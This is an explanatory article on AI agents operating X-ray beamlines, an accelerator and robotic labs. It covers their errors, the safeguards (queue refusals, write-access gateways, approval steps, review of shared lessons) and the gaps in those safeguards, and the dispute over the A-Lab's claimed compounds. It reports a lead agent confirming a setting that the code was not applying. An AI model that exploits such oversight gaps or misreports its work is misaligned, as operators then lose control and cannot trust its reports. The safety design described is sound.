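The o3 model was the best at reading images but scored zero on the easiest robot task because its code used invented functions in all four trials. No model produced code for a complete film without correction. In three trials o3 listed all 25 steps, but its code would have failed after 16 of them because it would have had the robot uncap a vial that nothing was holding.

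Corrections helped a great deal on the robot and less on the images, which fits how the memory works. A model can simply follow a stored note to close the clamp before opening the gripper, but a note cannot make it better at reading a position off the axes of a new image. Vriza and colleagues conclude that feedback had little effect on visual reasoning. The scores mostly support this, although GPT-4o picked the right particle in two of its four trials after correction. GPT-4o mini's rise from 0 to 50% on the same task came entirely from learning the right command.

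The paper also says that o3 outperformed the other models on the film task once it had feedback, but the supplement shows that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reached 100% too.

Four trials per model is a small test. Three of them used the same prompt with the model's randomness setting at zero, so they mostly check whether a model repeats itself. The fourth reworded the request. Even if all four trials were independent, a model that fails half the time would pass them all one time in 16, and a model that breaks something once in 100 runs would pass them all 96% of the time. It would take about 300 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than one in 100.

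Failures are more informative at this scale. A single invented function shows that a model can make this error, and that a person or a program should check for it before the robot moves. The improvement after correction is harder to interpret because the team tested the agents on the same tasks that people had just corrected. It shows that an agent can look up a lesson and apply it, but a new instrument or a different kind of film would be a better test of whether the lesson carries over.

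### Newer models and a microscope

All four of these models are now old, and later ones are better at reading positions from images. In *EAA*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed several models an image with a red crosshair and asked each model ten times for the crosshair's coordinates. GPT-4o was off by 32 pixels on average. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were off by roughly 10 or less, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview by less than 5, though it took more than 30 seconds to answer. The test used only one image, so it is weak evidence of how the models would do on a cluttered sample, but it suggests that the weakness Vriza and colleagues found was partly due to the models they used.

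The crosshair test comes from a paper on Experiment Automation Agents (EAA), a harness for operating microscopes at the Advanced Photon Source. The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and later in *npj Computational Materials*. EAA can pass images from the instrument to the language model and leave some steps to ordinary code. The team demonstrated it with GPT-5 at beamline 2-ID-D, which maps chemical elements by their X-ray fluorescence.

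In the focusing demonstration, the agent had to find the best position for a zone plate, the optic that focuses the X-rays. It scanned across a thin line on a test target, and software measured how wide the line looked. A narrower line means a sharper focus. The agent then moved the zone plate and took another image, and ordinary code calculated how far the view had drifted so that the next scan would cross the same line. The agent tried eight positions, first moving from −200 mm to −192 mm and then searching more finely between them, and settled on −193.5 mm.

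A short conventional program could do most of this search, since it amounts to finding the lowest point of a curve. The agent was more useful when the first scan was too blurred to show a clear peak. It repeated the scan instead of moving on, which broke the expected order of steps and triggered a warning, but the harness let it continue.

In another demonstration, the team asked the agent to find a Siemens star, a disk of radial spokes, on a gold test pattern. The agent moved across the pattern, saw part of the star in the sixth image, and stopped at the eighth with the star's center close to the middle of the view. According to Du and colleagues, a person would have read the center's coordinates from the seventh image and moved there exactly.

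The agent did better with a sample of dog cells. The user pasted a screenshot of one small area, without coordinates, and the agent found the area in the larger image and centered a scan on it. The user then asked for three closer scans with steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 micrometers and no more than 200 points in either direction. The agent chose a view of 120 by 80 micrometers. At 0.2 micrometers per step, this would have required 600 by 400 points, so it reduced the area to stay within the limit. It ran all three scans without further help.

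Each demonstration was a single run on a task that experts had prepared. The request for the Siemens star described its spokes, warned against confusing it with a disk of concentric circles, and suggested a search area and step size. A visiting scientist with an unfamiliar sample may not know what the interesting feature looks like, or whether there is one. In these runs, GPT-5 could do the job when someone had described it well. There is no success rate, and without a timed comparison it is hard to say how much work GPT-5 would save an experienced operator.

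### One scan at the nanoprobe

EAA has also run at the nanoprobe, the beamline used in Vriza and colleagues' trials. In the September 2026 paper on deploying agents, Du and colleagues describe a session in which a user had overview images of a patterned device, with a boundary between two regions running diagonally across the view. The user asked for a fine scan around the center of the boundary without giving coordinates.

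The agent found the boundary in the images and fitted a straight line to it:

y = −2045 − 0.58x

This equation describes the whole boundary, so the agent also had to decide where the middle was. It chose x = 1000, where the equation gives y = −2045 − 580 = −2625. The agent reported −2624, a difference small enough to be rounding. It called the fine-scan tool once with these coordinates, and ordinary code operated the instrument.

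The formula makes the agent's work easy to check, much easier than a plausible coordinate alone would be. An operator can draw the line over the overview image and see whether it follows the boundary. If the slope were −0.59 instead of −0.58, the scan would be 10 units lower at x = 1000, and whether that matters depends on the size of the scan. Du and colleagues call the session representative but do not say how often such requests succeed.

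The agent also had a written procedure for finding features, which suggested the tools to use. The user had decided that the boundary was worth scanning, and the agent turned "the center" into two numbers. That step is tedious for an expert and an obstacle for someone using the beamline for the first time.

### Fifty hours of agents and optimization together

The longest of these tests took place at Brookhaven. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), which has one Argonne co-author, describes a team of agents that ran for more than 50 active hours over three sessions. The agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming agents. One operated the beamline, another analyzed the data, and a third set up a Gaussian process that chose where to measure next. A single scientist gave them goals in plain language.

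The samples were films of nanocrystals, which pack together in regular patterns. In one session, the goal was to find where rod-shaped crystals were parallel to the beam. Later goals included tracing the boundary of a region and mapping which way the rods pointed. The rule for picking measurements also changed during the work. This is a harder test than a single request with a known answer, because the agents had to keep the experiment running as its goals changed.

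Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents and used them to reconstruct who proposed, approved or corrected what. Language models did most of the labeling, without seeing who had sent each message. Human annotators and models from another company checked samples. Between 61% and 67% of messages involved interpretation or judgment, and the rest were routine. In the first session, which involved a lot of setup, 46% of contributions concerned methods or science, compared with 56% to 61% in the later sessions.

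Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, so the agents did not simply carry out a plan. A participant could be an agent or the scientist, so some of these corrections may have involved no person.

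## Oversight and reliability in daily operation

At Brookhaven, the agents and the scientist corrected one another in conversation, but such corrections come too late if a mistake has already driven a motor into a detector. Du and colleagues therefore recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" in their September 2026 paper on deploying agents at the Advanced Photon Source.

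The limit on how far a motor can move should be set somewhere the model cannot change it, such as the motor's firmware, the control software or the ordinary code inside a tool. An instruction in the prompt is not a sufficient safeguard, because the model may misread it or fail to apply it. Speeds, exposure times and combinations of settings that could cause damage should be limited in the same way, and a request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware.

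Agents should also have as little write access as possible. The facility's control software, EPICS, gives every motor position, detector reading and magnet setting its own named channel. Du and colleagues suggest a gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS that would let the agent read selected channels and change only those its task requires. The restriction would hold even if the agent wrote its own code and opened its own connection, because the gateway is not part of the agent's software. Code that an agent writes should run under an account with few permissions, which can read the experiment's data but not overwrite them.

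APEXA, an assistant for a type of X-ray diffraction, already works partly this way. It divides 60 tools among five specialist agents, and the agent that moves motors has no tool for overwriting files.

### A request to move a motor during a scan

Dozens of the facility's beamlines now use the same software template to describe their instruments, so one program, BAIT MCP, can connect agents to all of them. It passes the agents' requests to the Bluesky Queue Server, which runs scans and other procedures one at a time.

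Suppose a scan is stepping a sample through the beam, and an agent asks to move one of the motors. If the motor moved, the rest of the data would come from the wrong places. The request goes through these steps:

1. The model replies with the name of the tool that changes a device setting, the name of the motor and the new position.
2. If the harness has an approval step, it shows the request to the operator, who in this case approves it.
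3. BAIT MCP sends the request to the Queue Server as a foreground task. Foreground tasks use the same single slot as scans.
4. The scan is occupying the slot, so the Queue Server refuses the request.
5. BAIT MCP returns an error with an explanation. The motor has not moved, and the agent can try again later or tell the user.

If the agent had only requested the motor's position, it would have received it, because readings run in the background. An agent can therefore monitor a scan without disturbing it.

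This protection works regardless of the model's judgment or the operator's attention, but it covers only requests that go through the Queue Server. A person at the manual controls, or another program connected directly to EPICS, could still move the motor. Du and colleagues recommend a common lock for people, scripts and agents, so that only the current holder can operate the instrument. The lock would record who holds it and expire if the holder's program crashed.

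The Queue Server checks only whether the instrument is free, so after the scan it would accept the same request even if the agent had picked the wrong motor, as Claude 3.5 did in the nanoprobe trials. Travel limits would stop the move only if it went too far. Otherwise, a person would have to notice the mistake when reading the request.

### Approval and shared lessons

BAIT MCP has no approval step of its own. Its developers left approval to the harness because that is where the operator is, and because separate approval rules in every tool server would soon become inconsistent. Du and colleagues acknowledge that if the harness has no approval step either, the model's tool calls will move hardware immediately.

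They also say their most useful decision was to keep the harness separate from the instrument tools, since this has let them change harnesses repeatedly without touching the control code. But the separation makes the approval step easy to drop, because a beamline could switch to a harness that doesn't require the operator's approval, and nothing on the instrument side would prevent it.

AutoPILOT, an assistant under development for beamlines in three sectors of the facility, avoids this problem by building review into the operator's interface. It can look up devices and draft commands, but the user reviews each command before it joins the queue or runs.

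People also need to check what agents learn. In the nanoprobe trials, a background agent decided which corrections to keep. Du and colleagues want a stricter process for lessons that many agents will share. An agent may propose a lesson, but the lesson becomes shared procedure only after testing and expert review. Each lesson should come with a record of who taught it, on which instrument, from what evidence, and under which conditions it applies. Staff should be able to return to an earlier version if a lesson turns out to be wrong.

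A bad lesson can spread further than a bad command. If a scientist tells an agent to reverse the sign of a motor's movement, the advice may be correct at that beamline and wrong at the next. Several agents may then repeat it, but their agreement adds no evidence if they all got it from the same logbook entry. An agent that remembers an earlier approval also does not have permission to repeat the action on that basis.

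Reviewed tools and procedures would naturally belong in a facility-wide hub that any harness could search. The paper's design centers on this hub, but it did not yet exist in September 2026. Each planned entry would point to a fixed version of the code, which nobody could replace without an administrator's approval.

### Osprey and the accelerator

A bad command at a beamline usually affects one experiment, but the accelerator supplies X-rays to all of them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Advanced Light Source, a similar facility in Berkeley, California, any interruption of the beam causes at least 30 minutes of lost time, sometimes several hours, and affects dozens of experiments.

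Both facilities use Osprey, a platform for running agents on control systems where mistakes can have serious consequences. At Argonne it mostly reads data. In one task, an agent searched two years of records for beam position monitors that had stopped responding, separated brief glitches from real faults and listed the worst units for repair. After an expert checked the procedure, staff made it reusable.

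In another task, the agent looked for the source of a 60-hertz vibration in the beam. It triggered a fast recording of the magnets' power supplies and found one with a much stronger 60-hertz signal than its neighbors. Staff have scheduled that supply for inspection. This is a sensible use of an agent whose reliability is uncertain, since a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary inspection but would not affect the beam.

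Osprey can also change settings, and it checks each change against a list of permitted channels and each channel's limit. At Argonne, agents change settings only as part of well-defined measurements. For example, an agent can measure the beam's emittance, which describes how widely its electrons spread in position and direction. The agent selects the configuration and starts a magnet scan, but existing code determines the steps of the scan.

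The Berkeley team requires an operator's approval for every change. Hellert and colleagues estimate that their agent still cut the preparation for one experiment from several hours to a few minutes. The measurement itself takes about an hour, so a short pause for approval would use up little of the time saved.

Argonne's accelerator has a few million control channels and no equivalent of the beamlines' single queue. Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same subsystem, so two agents could spoil each other's measurements even if each stays within its limits. Du and colleagues say this has not been a practical problem while agents can change so little, but that Osprey will need arbitration as more agents are added and they are allowed to change more.

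### What is in place and what Argonne has measured

The September paper mixes descriptions of working systems with advice, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

| Safeguard | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refusing motor moves during a scan | In place for requests through the Queue Server |
| Limits on the accelerator settings an agent can change | In place in Osprey |
| Gateway that blocks unapproved changes at beamlines | Recommendation |
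| Common lock for people, scripts and agents | Recommendation |
| Approval before consequential actions | Depends on the harness |
| Facility-wide hub for reviewed tools and procedures | Planned |
| Arbitration between agents on the accelerator | Not yet available |

Du and colleagues report no rates of failure, human intervention or damage. They explain why the Queue Server should refuse a badly timed request, but not how often this happens or how often operators reject a request. An operator who approves everything without reading it provides no protection, and only a record of rejected requests and missed errors would show whether operators are doing this.

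For its wider plans, the team proposes measuring how accurate agents' diagnoses are, how long agents take to reach a supported finding and how much effort they require from operators. It calls these "proposed evaluation dimensions, not measured results". The paper also recommends logging every tool call and human override, which would provide most of the missing numbers.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign by a team in Toronto in which an AI agent ran samples on a chemical analyzer. A researcher approves the goal, the method, the samples and the maximum number of injections, and the agent works within those limits. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, or 2.6%. Eight were duplicates, three came when the instrument was busy or its queue was full, and one came before the researcher had switched the agent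 on. The agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

Even there, one important change was made without formal approval. The researcher wanted more injections, but the interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the database. Liu and colleagues also did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

### Who caught the errors at Brookhaven

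Software can block a forbidden command, but it often cannot determine whether a permitted one makes scientific sense. In the Brookhaven audit, which gives some idea of who notices such errors, Luthra and colleagues found that most corrections were shared and that 40–55% involved more than one AI agent, counting any agent that introduced, caught or fixed the error.

The agent that led the team introduced 45–61% of the errors and caught 41–48%, including many of its own. The scientist's catches of other participants' errors made up 18% of corrections in the first and third sessions and 8% in the second. These shares are modest, but they include some errors that the agents had already missed.

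In one case, the steering software had a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing. Another agent found that the code was not applying the setting and fixed the fault. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong one of two crystal structures, and that some of the fitted orientations came from data without a valid peak.

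The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. This is a good reason to have people and agents check each other. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because the audit's percentages include only errors that somebody noticed. Luthra and colleagues also studied only one scientist at one beamline.

Agents may make this kind of checking harder to arrange because they leave fewer people who might notice that a plot looks wrong. An autonomous experiment at the beamline used to need three experts, one each for measurement, analysis and optimization, and about six hours to set up. The team estimates that one scientist could now set up a basic experiment in about an hour.

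### Robots that stop at night

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026, *Scientific American*) describes nights at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley. The A-Lab makes inorganic powders and, according to the article, works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

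A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container can stop the work, and the robots cannot always restart themselves. The system then alerts a graduate student, who may be asleep, by email and Slack. The student can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

A self-driving laboratory can run unattended for long periods, but somebody is still on call. If the work stops, the laboratory loses time and perhaps a sample, but a false result is unlikely because a person finds out about the stoppage. In the A-Lab's best-known failure, by contrast, the robots kept working but the software misinterpreted the measurements.

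### The dispute over the A-Lab's compounds

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. The angles and strengths of the scattered beams depend on how the atoms are arranged, so the pattern helps identify the compound.

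Software used the diffraction pattern to identify the compounds that the product seemed to contain. It then adjusted a model of their crystal structures until the calculated pattern matched the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the target made up more than half the product, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success; otherwise, it tried another recipe.

Different materials can be hard to tell apart because their X-ray diffraction patterns can be almost the same. The calculations used to choose the A-Lab's targets gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. In a solid mixture of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for instance, sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of site. An ordered version of a known disordered material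 might count as new, but the A-Lab would have to show that it had made that version.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 41 compounds and two more that the Berkeley team had made with human help. They concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered materials, and other diffraction patterns fitted mixtures of known compounds better than the claimed target. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

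Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He offered more data to support the compounds and wrote that the team had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without such help. That is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a demonstration, but it does not support the claim of 41 new compounds, because a compound's novelty does not depend on who analyzed it.

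In *Author Correction* (*Nature*, 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound from the results because it had mistakenly been in the software's training data, leaving 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They reanalyzed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The new analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four inconclusive, which lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

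The machine was right 36 times out of 40, or 90% of the time, by the standard of the corrected paper, which counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. This makes the figure a poor measure of how many new materials the A-Lab found. The data are also still partly in dispute. Szymanski and colleagues say that each of the 36 patterns fits well only when the target is included, while Leeman and colleagues preferred known materials as the explanation for most of them. Different crystals can give the same pattern, so further analysis may not settle every case.

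*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic science, recommends confirming results with an independent measurement technique and reporting separate totals for attempted, claimed and confirmed materials.

In the corrected results, models trained on published recipes supplied the successful recipe for 30 of the 36 compounds. Only the other six depended on the closed loop, in which the A-Lab learns from its own failed attempts.

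The safeguards that protect Argonne's motors and magnets would not have prevented this dispute. The A-Lab's robots could weigh, heat and measure every sample correctly and still pass the data to software that misidentified the product. Du and colleagues recommend that agents analyzing data leave the calculations to tested software and show the evidence behind their answers. Dr. XAS, an Argonne assistant for X-ray absorption data, displays the fitted curves, the uncertainties and the assumptions behind the fit. A specialist can use these to find a mistake, but only if someone asks for a review. Repeating the experiment, as Polybot does with its films, is a good way to catch a badly made sample, but software that misinterprets the data from one good sample will probably make the same mistake with the next.
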